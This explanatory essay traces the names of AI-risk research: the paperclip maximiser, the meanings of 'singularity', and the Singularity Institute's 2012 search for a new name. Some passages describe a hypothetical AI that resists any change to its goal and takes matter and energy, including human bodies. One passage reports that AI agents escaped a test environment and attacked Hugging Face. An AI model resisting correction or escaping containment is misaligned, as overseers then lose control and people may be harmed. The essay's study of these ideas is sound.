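# Names for AI-risk research: how they were chosen and how their meanings changed

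## What a name does for a research field, and how terms change meaning

AI-risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do severe harm, up to and including human extinction, and of what people can do beforehand to prevent it. The work runs from philosophy and mathematics to experiments on commercial AI models and advice to governments. Around 2000 it was the concern of a small circle who argued on internet mailing lists; companies, universities and governments now employ people to do it. They have never settled on what to call it. The main names, with the date of each:

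- 1965: "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's phrase for what would follow once machines could design better machines.
- 1993: "the technological singularity", in an essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The Singularity Institute, which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, took its name from the idea.
- 2001: "Friendly AI", from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.
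- 2002: "existential risk", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.
- 2014: "the control problem", from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- About 2015: "AI alignment", with "AI safety" in use beside it.
- September 2026: "Super Intelligence", the US executive branch's official term for everything that US law defines as artificial intelligence.

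People kept using older names after new ones appeared. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses "superintelligence", "the singularity hypothesis", "friendliness" and "existential risks" within a few pages. It does not use "alignment" or "AI safety", although many people would now classify its subject under both.

### Organisation, field, problem

The list mixes names for three sorts of thing: organisations, fields, and phenomena or problems. An organisation's name is the easiest to change, since its board can do so quickly, and its main use is to let donors, recruits and journalists recognise who they are dealing with. Nobody owns the name of a field, so it changes only when enough people start using another. Until then, students use it as a search term and funders use it to judge which applications are in scope. The name of a phenomenon or problem needs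 a definition, because people want to make claims about the thing that are true or false.

Confusion starts when one term has several of these uses. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines "artificial intelligence" as both a kind of behaviour in machines and the research area that tries to produce it, and adds that people sometimes use the term informally for human-level AI. "Friendly AI" meant both a kind of machine and the study of how to build one. The Singularity Institute took its name from a phenomenon, so public opinion of the phenomenon carried over to the organisation. Changing one name also leaves related names unchanged. The copy of *Creating Friendly AI* now in circulation gives Yudkowsky's affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name the Singularity Institute took only in 2013, but the title still uses the 2001 name for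 the problem.

A vague word may suit one of these purposes and hinder another. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, thought "artificial intelligence" was a fine name for an academic department, where it can express an aspiration, but they objected to such words in technical arguments. One of their examples comes from AI-risk research. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote an equation in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the "optimization power" that people and machines apply to it, divided by how hard the system is to improve. The equation makes sense only if intelligence and optimization power can each be measured by a single number, and the words make that assumption easy to miss.

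### How a term changes

Drift is a shift in a term's common meaning away from its original definition. It can go in several directions.

A term broadens when it comes to cover more than the people who coined it intended. The psychologist Nick Haslam called this "concept creep" when he described it in his own field. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) examines six concepts (abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice) and distinguishes horizontal expansion, to qualitatively new phenomena, from vertical expansion, to milder ones. "Bullying" has expanded horizontally if it used to mean something schoolchildren did to each other and now includes office colleagues, and vertically if one cruel remark now counts where the word used to require a long campaign. "AI safety" can expand both ways, horizontally from extinction to biased hiring software and vertically from extinction to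 an accident that injures one person. Haslam meant his phrase to be neutral, and a wider concept is sometimes a better one. Broadening is bad when it becomes dilution, where a term covers so much that it no longer picks out its original subject. Haslam's evidence is about psychology, so applying it to AI is an analogy, though a fairly close one, because his six concepts all concern harm, as "safety" and "risk" do.

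Some machine learning terms have also broadened. In the older statistical sense, a generative model describes how the data are distributed, either as p(x), the probability of an input x, or as p(x, y), the joint probability of an input and its label. A discriminative model describes only p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. Lipton and Steinhardt observed that by 2018 researchers applied "generative model" to anything that produced realistic-looking output, including some discriminative models. This wider use hid the fact that several of the popular new systems could not infer one part of an input from another.

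The meaning of a term can also narrow. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge of AI, and then became the name for making accurate predictions on particular datasets. Lipton and Steinhardt cite an examination of one such dataset, built from news articles, in which a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions and only 2% required several sentences; the remaining 25% were ambiguous or contained errors. Someone who hears that a machine has mastered reading comprehension will picture something other than answering such questions. Narrowing can therefore make a field appear to have solved a problem when it has only given the problem's name to an easier one.

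Sometimes a term's new meaning replaces the old one. In statistics, "covariate shift" meant specifically that the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation p(y | x) between inputs and labels stays fixed. An influential 2015 paper on a training technique called batch normalization used the phrase for any change in the distribution of a model's inputs. In 2018 that paper was the first Google Scholar result for "covariate shift", so a newcomer who looked the term up there would learn the newer meaning.

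More often the old sense survives and people use one word for different things without noticing, a problem called overloading. To "deconvolve" is to reverse a mathematical operation called convolution, but deep-learning researchers began to use "deconvolution" for a different operation that enlarges an image inside a neural network. Readers must work out which meaning is intended, and Lipton and Steinhardt found one paper that used "upconvolution (deconvolution)" to be clear. They borrow Marvin Minsky's label "suitcase words" for terms that pack many meanings together, and they include "interpretability" among them. Two papers on interpretability may appear to be in dialogue but be about different concepts.

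Finally, a term's connotation can change while its definition stays the same. A word may become embarrassing, partisan or fashionable because of events unrelated to the research. Terms borrowed from ordinary speech are the most vulnerable. Researchers have named techniques "curiosity" and "fear", and Lipton and Steinhardt complain that such names bring in associations nobody has argued for. They also point out that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, each later paper has "no choice but to confuse its readers", whether it keeps the term or replaces it.

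All this rests on examples that two researchers picked for a workshop debate, and they said they were not offering a balanced view. The examples show that the confusions occur, but the paper does not measure how many readers were confused or how much research was misdirected.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known thought experiment in AI risk has been through nearly all of these changes. A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry by Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the field's vocabulary took shape, defines this goal formally. If paperclip i lasts for tᵢ seconds, the value of a future to the agent is the sum of all the tᵢ, and the agent always picks the action with the highest expected sum. Such an agent will not exchange its goal for a nicer one, because it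 would then make fewer paperclips. It will also seek energy, better technology and matter, including the matter in human bodies, because more of each means more paperclips.

The definition leaves open how an AI would come to have such a goal, and the later confusion is about exactly that.

The paperclips appear twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper. They first illustrate the claim that an artificial mind need not share human motives. Its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. They appear again when well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". No factory owner installs the AI and nobody gives it an order; the only factories are the ones the superintelligence makes out of the earth and then more and more of space. Bostrom discusses badly worded requests elsewhere in the paper,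 and rather hopefully, since people could ask the superintelligence to work out what they had really meant. But the paragraph about the programmers' mistake ends with a warning to be careful what we wish for, which is probably why readers came away thinking of wishes.

Yudkowsky (2004) used the paperclip example on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, while arguing with Keith Henson over whether a mind could go on learning and keep a fixed goal. Henson suspected that a mind that thought about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, or to report covers, or lose interest in fastening papers together. They were not arguing about how anyone's instructions were worded. It is hard to say whether Bostrom or Yudkowsky thought of the example first. In the Alignment Forum's revision history for the LessWrong entry, editors credit first Bostrom, then conversations between the two "circa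 2003", then Yudkowsky on the extropians' mailing list, which is older than SL4.

By 2014, the paperclip story included a person who gives the AI its goal. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom described what happens if "you" give an AI "an explicit goal" such as maximising paperclips. A review of his book on the website Fourmilab added a paperclip factory that installs a powerful computer to run its design, manufacturing and purchasing. The reviewer asked readers to assume that people can specify the machine's motivation and that this motivation will never change. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* came to describe an AI "tasked with manufacturing paperclips", and Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* connected the automated factory with a computer game in which the player maximises paperclips. Bostrom has also told the factory version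 in interviews, as a cartoon example of a wider class of failures, so misreporting by journalists doesn't fully explain the change.

The difference matters because the two versions call for different remedies. If the machine faithfully pursues a careless order, people should learn to write better orders. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, retells the popular version with a man called John who asks his AI, Mary, for as many paperclips as she can get. The post objects that this makes Mary seem like an evil genie who would have behaved if John had been more precise. A real system might ignore John's words and pursue paperclips because of some quirk in its training, in which case more precise wording wouldn't help. Researchers now call the failure to ask for the right thing *outer* misalignment, and the system's failure to adopt the goal it was given *inner*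 misalignment.

LessWrong's editors renamed their entry on the paperclip maximizer *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. According to the entry, many people had thought the AI was following an instruction to manufacture paperclips, whereas Yudkowsky has since said that he intended a lesson about inner alignment failure. The new name prevents that misreading because nobody would order a machine to make microscopic molecular squiggles. The change came after September 2020, when GreaterWrong's copy of the entry, *Paperclip Maximizer*, still had the old title, and no later than April 2023.

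An earlier revision stated the claim about the original lesson as fact. The editors then changed it to a report of what Yudkowsky said afterwards, which seems right. The inner/outer vocabulary dates from 2019, and Bostrom's programmers, who make a mistake while designing a goal system, do not fit neatly on the inner side. If anything, they are closer to the outer side. The safest reading of the early texts is that they were about what such a goal would lead to and left its origin vague. Later users narrowed the term in opposite directions, which left it with more than one meaning.

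The meaning of "paperclip maximizer" also broadened, as in a 2021 LessWrong post titled "Matt Levine spots IRL Paperclip Maximizer in Reddit". Its connotation changed too, as a bland example became a joke and a mascot. According to the entry, paperclips were chosen because they had so little emotional load compared with, say, curing cancer or winning wars. LessWrong users then nicknamed the machine Clippy, after the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, and one posted about a Halloween costume.

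The new title has not settled what the term means. Much of the retitled entry is still about paperclips, including the part that explains why the machine would make itself more intelligent. In the comments on LessWrong, one reader asks whether every inner-misaligned superintelligence must be a squiggle maximiser or whether only one class of them is. Another calls the boundary between paperclips and squiggles arbitrary. The old title remains as a separate entry, which editors updated in October 2025. The popular reading also persists outside the site. *Let's make paperclips!*, a blog post by Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, introduces the paperclip maximiser as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI.

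### Four tests for a name

These cases suggest four questions to ask of any name in the field.

1. Does a newcomer guess the subject correctly? Most people meet a term before they meet its definition, and many never get to the definition.
2. Does the name exclude what it should? A name that nothing contradicts will broaden until a funder or a legislator can no longer use it to pick out the original problem.
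3. Do serious people accept it? A scientist has to be able to put the word in a grant application, and an official in a speech, without first apologising for it.
4. Does it survive a change in the work? In 2003 Bostrom could recommend building a superintelligence with an explicit, declared top goal. Engineers now train AI systems on data and do not write their goals in line by line, and a name that depended on the older picture would mislead people about the newer one.

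A name can do well on one of these and badly on another. "Paperclip maximiser" immediately gives newcomers a vivid picture, but the picture is slightly wrong. "Squiggle maximiser" avoids that error but leaves them with almost no picture.

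## "Singularity": one word for several theses

"Singularity" had several meanings before most people had heard of it, whereas the paperclip maximiser got its second meaning from readers after Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about it. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no well-defined value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. In physics, it is a place where the equations stop giving usable answers, such as the centre of a black hole. Technology writers borrowed the word for a coming event in human history, but they have never agreed on which event.

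### From an obituary to an essay

The earliest use that later writers cite is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of one of the founders of computing, who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. He gave the subject one sentence, did not mention thinking machines, and left it unclear whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or his own. In mathematics, an essential singularity is the worst-behaved kind, because near one a function of a complex variable comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam was a mathematician, but he may not have meant the term so exactly. He described the article as "written in haste" in correspondence about a draft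 (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957).

I. J. Good later described a mechanism that could produce such a break, without using the word "singularity". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would be designing them.

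Vinge (1993) brought the word and the mechanism together in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

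Vinge quoted both Ulam and Good. He thought von Neumann still meant ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge himself "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later in the essay, however, he writes of "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". These are different, since a superhuman mind might never manage to improve itself. He based his dates on a third idea, the steady progress of computer hardware. He combined the three into one argument, in which we can estimate from the hardware trend when superhuman minds will arrive, and their arrival starts a runaway, after which nobody can predict what will happen. He expected no singularity if hardware progress levelled off too early.

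People also credit Vinge with the phrase "event horizon", which in physics is the boundary around a black hole that light from inside cannot cross. Reason (2007) attributed the comparison to him, as did *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of answers to common questions about Friendly AI, which cited his 1993 essay. A commenter on the draft pointed out that the essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, Vinge had compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, not to its event horizon. Another commenter objected that physics works at an event horizon and breaks down only at or near the singularity.

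### The three theses

*Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) separates three theses about the Singularity and gives each a core claim and a strong claim. Yudkowsky disliked hearing the theses mixed into what he called "Singularity paste".

Accelerating change is a thesis about technology in general. Its premises are that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, and that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. The core claim is that the recent past is therefore a poor guide to how much change is coming. Something that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty, but a person who extended the first two years' gain in a straight line would expect it to grow only elevenfold. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict fairly precisely when a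 new technology will arrive. Yudkowsky listed the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil among the advocates of accelerating change.

The event horizon thesis is about what humans can foresee. Human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. The core claim is that if technology improves on human intelligence, the source of progress will change, and the future will then differ in kind from the past and be weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. It needs the further premise that predicting what a mind will do requires being at least as intelligent as that mind. On this premise, you would have to play chess as well as IBM's computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

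In the intelligence explosion thesis, intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, each gain helps bring about the next. This is the core claim, and Good argued for roughly this much. But such a feedback loop can still die out. Yudkowsky's strong claim therefore adds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If this average, k, is below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements, counting itself, which is two if k is 0.5 and ten if k is 0.9. If k stays above 1, the chain grows until it meets some outside limit, as a nuclear chain reaction does. The value of k doesn't determine how long each step takes. Yudkowsky expected the rise to be fast because the new minds would run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

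The core claims support each other, as they do in Vinge's essay, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who uses Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to forecast the world of 2099 must assume that superhuman minds will neither speed up progress nor make it unforeseeable.

Each thesis can also be true in a world where another is false:

| What happens | Accelerating change | Event horizon | Intelligence explosion |
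|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in computer chips stalls, but a program rewrites itself until it is far more intelligent than any human | Strong claim false | Core claim true | True |
| Computing and gene sequencing stay on their curves, but nobody builds a mind more intelligent than a human, and forecasts keep coming true | True | False | False |
| Engineers build one superhuman mind, but neither they nor it can find a way to improve it | Could be either | Core claim true | False |
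| A machine with a known goal improves itself at a runaway pace | Could be either | Core claim true, strong claim false | True |

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* develops the possibility in the top row. It describes a "software intelligence explosion," in which AI-driven improvements in software are enough for rapid and accelerating progress, without any improvement in chips. The example shows that the idea is coherent, which is enough for the distinction, but not whether such an explosion is likely.

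The case of a machine with a known goal matters most for AI risk. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, people can argue that a paperclip maximiser would seek energy and matter without knowing how it would get them. If the strong event horizon claim were true, nobody would have grounds for saying that a superintelligence was likely to be dangerous or that a different design would make it safer. Vinge didn't stick to the strong claim either. After saying our models must be discarded, he suggested that superhuman minds would communicate at variable bandwidths and might copy and merge parts of themselves.

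### Kurzweil and Singularity University

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a much larger audience. It extrapolates exponential trends, and the LessWrong entry on the singularity gives Moore's law, internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans as examples. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a singularity in 2045, when progress would be so fast that people could keep up only by merging with their machines. The book also touches on the other theses. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* observed that AI plays a major part in it and that some of Kurzweil's remarks about prediction are close to Vinge's. Still, the book became known for its exponential curves and its dates.

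The mathematical metaphor fits accelerating change worst, because an exponential curve has no singularity. Its value is finite at every date, and from every point on it the curve looks steep ahead and flat behind. A real singularity requires growth faster than exponential. For example, if a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so that dx/dt = cx², then x(t) = x₀/(1 − cx₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(cx₀). Kurzweil's singularity is a period when change is too fast for unaided humans, so its start depends on how much change they can handle.

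Within a few years, people who used the word in another sense found that others took them for followers of Kurzweil. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* admits that he made this mistake when he interviewed Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, in 2008, and that the conversation went badly. The two men's organisations were also easy to confuse. Kurzweil helped the institute launch its annual Singularity Summit in 2006, and the institute listed him as a board member for a time. According to someone who later read the minutes, for most of that time he didn't know he was on the board, because of a miscommunication.

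Kurzweil then became the driving force behind Singularity University, founded in 2008 to teach people about new technologies and encourage their development. *The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong post about the two organisations, says that they had almost nothing in common except the word. The post argues that the university had little to do with the singularity even by Kurzweil's definition. His book is about a transformation of the human condition around the 2040s, while the university mostly dealt with the next generation of gadgets and methods. Yudkowsky called this "technoyay". Graduates had begun to call the university simply "Singularity", as in "I was at Singularity last week". The post suggests that people stop using the word if this is what it now means.

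A commenter replied that the university would certainly dispute this. If the singularity is the point at which accelerating change transforms the world, helping people contribute to the acceleration is singularity work. That defence is reasonable, but it also shows how the term became diluted. Almost any new technology contributes to accelerating change, so a name based on that thesis excludes very little.

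Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, made a similar complaint when Kurzweil announced the university. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reports his view that superintelligence would have a huge impact whether other technology was speeding up, slowing down or standing still. He concluded that a technology's importance depended largely on whether it helped to create superintelligence, and of which kind, and that "the rest is just decoration". One reader asked whether a cure for AIDS was decoration. Anissimov put it harshly, but the two sides did disagree about what people should work on, and both described their work with the same word.

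### The reputation of the word

The word also came to suggest that the person using it was a crank. Yudkowsky called this "dreaded fourth meaning" apocalyptism: some crazy nerds believe that an unspecified huge nerd thing is going to happen, and it is all "geek religion". He complained that people picked up this meaning from a blog post about a newspaper article, without encountering any of the three theses. The *Scientific American* interviewer introduced Yudkowsky as an example of a smart person with beliefs the interviewer found preposterous, alongside a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. Futurismic described Kurzweil's presentation as quasi-religious and noted that several transhumanists were suddenly distancing themselves from him in the hope of gaining respectability. *The Singularity Wars* called "singularity" a taboo word, as "artificial intelligence" had been in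 the software industry since the early 1990s.

Most of this testimony comes from people who preferred one of the other theses and had reason to resent Kurzweil's success. None of them counted how often the public used the word in each sense, or tested what listeners thought of someone who used it. But the complaints are consistent, even though they come from different kinds of sources, including a hostile journalist.

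### Keeping the word or dropping it

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers kept the word and defined it as an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite. This moderate sense lies between two others the paper mentions, a loose one in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences and a strict one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers argued that AI will reach at least human level; if it does, it will go on to exceed human level; and if it does that, it will reach superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that no disaster, deliberate decision to stop or other obstacle prevents it. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive.

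The case for an intelligence explosion depends largely on the step from human-level AI to something better. If people create AI by copying a brain they don't understand, they may have no idea how to make a better one. Chalmers answered that AI will lead to an intelligence explosion if people produce it by an "extendible method", which he defined as "a method that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). A critic can accept everything Kurzweil wrote about hardware and still deny that such a method exists. Blending the theses into "Singularity paste" prevents this kind of precise disagreement.

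Chalmers's approach had some success. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *The Singularity* (2012), acknowledged that some people treated the notion "with derision", and cited his paper as a reason to take it seriously. But a definition in a paper helps only that paper's readers. The LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* still told newcomers that the term had several meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

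Bostrom wrote of "the singularity hypothesis" in 2003 but dropped the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He explained that people had used it in many different senses and that it had picked up techno-utopian, almost millenarian, associations. Since most of this was irrelevant to his argument, he preferred more exact terms, chiefly "superintelligence" and Good's "intelligence explosion", which already named the one thesis he needed. The Singularity Institute had removed the word from its own name in 2013.

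### Claims that the singularity has begun

The leaders of AI companies have since taken up the word again. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that borrows from all three theses. It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but then contradicts the event horizon thesis by giving a year-by-year forecast, with AI systems that reach novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. Altman expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable".

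He comes closer to the intelligence explosion thesis. AI tools now help researchers build better AI, and he calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while conceding that it differs from an AI that updates its own code entirely on its own. This is a weak form of the core claim, since humans are still involved. He asserts the accelerating change thesis without reservation, describing exponential progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. A smooth curve fits the idea of a gentle singularity, which makes little sense if "singularity" means what Vinge meant by it.

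Readers disagreed about what Altman had claimed. Fortune (2025) explained "event horizon" as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. This applies Good's meaning to a phrase that is supposedly Vinge's. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the tone because he thought Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

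In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that the interview came out days after AI agents running on OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman's reasons were mostly economic. He spoke of the largest economic change since the Industrial Revolution and of AI doing 30 to 40% of the work people do now. Reports differ on what the percentage meant. In China, 凤凰网's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026) presented it as the share of work AI can already do, while in Bulgaria, Vesti.bg's *„Чаках това през целия си живот* presented it as the share AI might eventually do. On either reading, a large economic change is compatible with all three theses and implies none of them, though it is closest to accelerating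 change.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and co-founded OpenAI, made at least five such statements in 2026, and they don't all mean the same thing:

- In January, according to LaPresse (2026), he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". His comparison is about irreversibility and has nothing to do with prediction. He also said that AI was growing exponentially, which is accelerating change.
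- On 31 January he saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, quotes his next sentence, which was about how little of the sun's power humanity uses. If that was meant as a measure of progress, it is again closest to accelerating change.
- In July he wrote "We are in the Singularity" under a post about recent AI advances, including the Hugging Face attack. This is a bare announcement with no thesis attached.
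- On 31 July, as 凤凰网 reported it in translation, he said that AI had surpassed humans in many respects. This points towards Vinge's criterion of superhuman intelligence but falls short of it, since a pocket calculator surpasses humans in one respect.
- In a later exchange about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, he declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. Here he did assert what Vinge regarded as the essence of the event.

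Only the last of these drew a substantive reply. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Although Musk had not said which model he meant, he and LeCun were disagreeing about the same question, whether machines are more capable than people. Electrek (2026) was more suspicious of Musk's motives, noting that he had forecast human-level AI for 2025, moved the date to 2026 when that year passed, and made his newest claims while Tesla's sales were falling.

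Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face attack was not the singularity. In his view, AI would have to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these agents were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. None of Yudkowsky's three theses requires any of these conditions, since an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company whose machines did exactly what their owners wanted.

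Press definitions have drifted too. Ma says the word usually means the point where AI surpasses human intelligence and control and improves itself, and treats Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines as a different definition. 凤凰网 credits Kurzweil with the idea of self-improvement that outruns human control. Quiroz-Gutierrez credits him with the idea of a break after which progress cannot be predicted, which is closer to Vinge's view. A few news reports are thin evidence, but they suggest that journalists still associate the word with Kurzweil while defining it much as Good and Vinge might have. If so, the people who gave up "singularity" because the public took it to mean accelerating change were responding to a meaning that did not last.

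Knowing whether an intelligence explosion has started requires evidence about the feedback loop. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from the autumn of 2026, returns to Vinge and Good and offers some. It cites a report by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, that Anthropic's models wrote 80% of the company's new code in May. The figure is relevant because one generation of AI is helping to build the next. But the share of code that machines write doesn't measure k, since it could reach 100% while each improvement remained harder to find than the one before.

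## How the Singularity Institute chose a new name

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of the Singularity Institute, told a story about a man who had come across the institute's website and was wondering whether to support it. The man sent the institute's short summary of its case to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, though the summary did not mention accelerating change and most of the institute's researchers had no firm view on Moore's law. Muehlhauser supposed that the researcher had seen the word "Singularity" and read no further.

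Muehlhauser's *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012), a LessWrong post, opens with this story. He also had a friend in Britain who never used the word "singularity" when talking about AI risk, because the people he knew thought the accelerating-change singularity was "a bit mental". The word still often meant an intelligence explosion in the technical literature, and LessWrong readers were fond of it. Muehlhauser didn't think either was a strong reason to keep it if it drove away the people the institute most wanted to reach.

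One reader had similarly seen a prestigious academic dismiss the institute because of its name alone. Another doubted that explaining the different kinds of singularity would help, because people who associated the word with Kurzweil might conclude that technology obsessives were having a doctrinal squabble that wasn't worth looking into.

The opening story is weaker evidence than it looks, because Muehlhauser was guessing what the researcher had read. A commenter suggested that the researcher might have skimmed the summary, where the claim that AI beyond some threshold would "snowball" sounds a lot like accelerating change. If so, the institute needed to rewrite its summary, and a new name would have made no difference.

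### The candidates

Muehlhauser offered four names "without trying too hard" and planned to collect more and do some market testing. He had asked LessWrong for help with a name before, when the institute was setting up a separate organization to teach clear thinking under the working title "Rationality Group". A user called beoShaffer suggested the name that organization adopted, the Center for Applied Rationality.

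"The Center for AI Safety" was the most popular of the four, and several readers thought it was the most accurate description of what the institute did. One preferred "Center for Safe AI", which suggests people trying to make AI safe, whereas "AI safety" might suggest people who only worry about it or lobby for regulations. Others disliked the word "safety". It reminded one reader of parents telling their children to fasten their seatbelts, and another asked who would want to join people worrying about the safety of something that didn't exist yet. The most serious complaint was that the name also covered AI that already existed in 2012, such as the software in self-driving cars, which the institute did no work on. A hostile commenter said that taking such a name without any plans to make cars safer would be "nothing short of lying".

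"The I. J. Good Institute" would have honoured the statistician who described the intelligence explosion. One reader thought it was the most prestigious of the four names. But hardly anyone outside LessWrong had heard of Good, so people would assume he had founded the institute, or read "Good" as an adjective and expect a charity or a religious group. Even people who recognised the name might not know about his work on intelligent machines.

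"Beneficial Architectures Research" made readers think of earthquakes, bridges and better buildings. One person defended the name, saying that "architecture" at least conveyed that the institute studied how algorithms fit together.

"A.I. Impacts Research" read like a sentence with "impacts" as the verb. Its supporters liked it because people can agree that AI will have an impact, and that somebody should think about it, without accepting an unusual theory. Its critics found it too neutral, since it left open whether the institute wanted to do anything about those impacts.

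Readers proposed dozens more, many of them jokes. The serious ones mostly used one of four expressions:

- *Friendly.* "Institute for Friendly Artificial Intelligence" used the institute's own technical term. Several readers objected that outsiders would imagine androids built for companionship, or some kind of therapy. A defender called this misreading useful, because a layman's idea of a friendly machine is close to what the institute wanted. Someone suggested asking a few laymen, but nobody in the discussion reported having done it.
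- *Risk reduction.* Muehlhauser's post had already called the institute an "AI Risk Reduction organization", and one reader asked why it shouldn't simply use that. The phrase gives donors a purpose and drew few objections. But one reader who liked names of this sort warned that they could make it harder for the institute to build an AI itself one day, and might put off donors who wanted AI sooner.
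- *Ethics.* "Institute for Machine Ethics" had the advantage of an existing academic literature. Unfortunately, that literature was mostly about AI systems with narrow abilities, and one reader thought that the word "machine" suggested robots.
- *Existential risk.* With a name like "The Center for Reducing Existential Risk", outsiders might assume that the institute had compared many dangers before settling on AI. The reader who made this argument asked how the charity evaluator GiveWell would look if it were called "GiveToMalariaCauses". A sceptic replied that the institute had settled on AI very early in its history, with little time for comparisons. The name would then have advertised an inquiry that hadn't taken place.

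Two proposals were mainly about status. The reader who proposed "Center for Emerging Technology Safety" advised the institute to consider what donors and employees would like to brag about at dinner parties. Another reader argued against putting safety or friendliness in the name, because both make people think of Hollywood. This reader wanted the name to suggest advanced technical research and perhaps a link to a university, as "Institute for Advanced Study" does, and proposed "Center for Advanced AI Research". Someone answered that this name might frighten people worried about AI.

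The table below applies the four tests for a name to the old name, the main candidates and the name the institute eventually chose. Some entries are judgement calls based on what LessWrong readers expected outsiders to think.

| Name | Does a newcomer guess the subject? | Does it exclude what it should? | Do serious people accept it? | Does it survive a change in the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
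| Singularity Institute | No, guesses Kurzweil | No | Often not | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | Roughly | No, also covers self-driving cars | Mostly | Yes, unless it builds AI |
| I. J. Good Institute | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Beneficial Architectures Research | No, guesses buildings | No | Doubtful | Only if it keeps designing AI |
| A.I. Impacts Research | Partly | No, covers every effect of AI | Probably | Mostly |
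| Institute for Friendly AI | Partly | Yes, for those who know the term | Doubtful | No |
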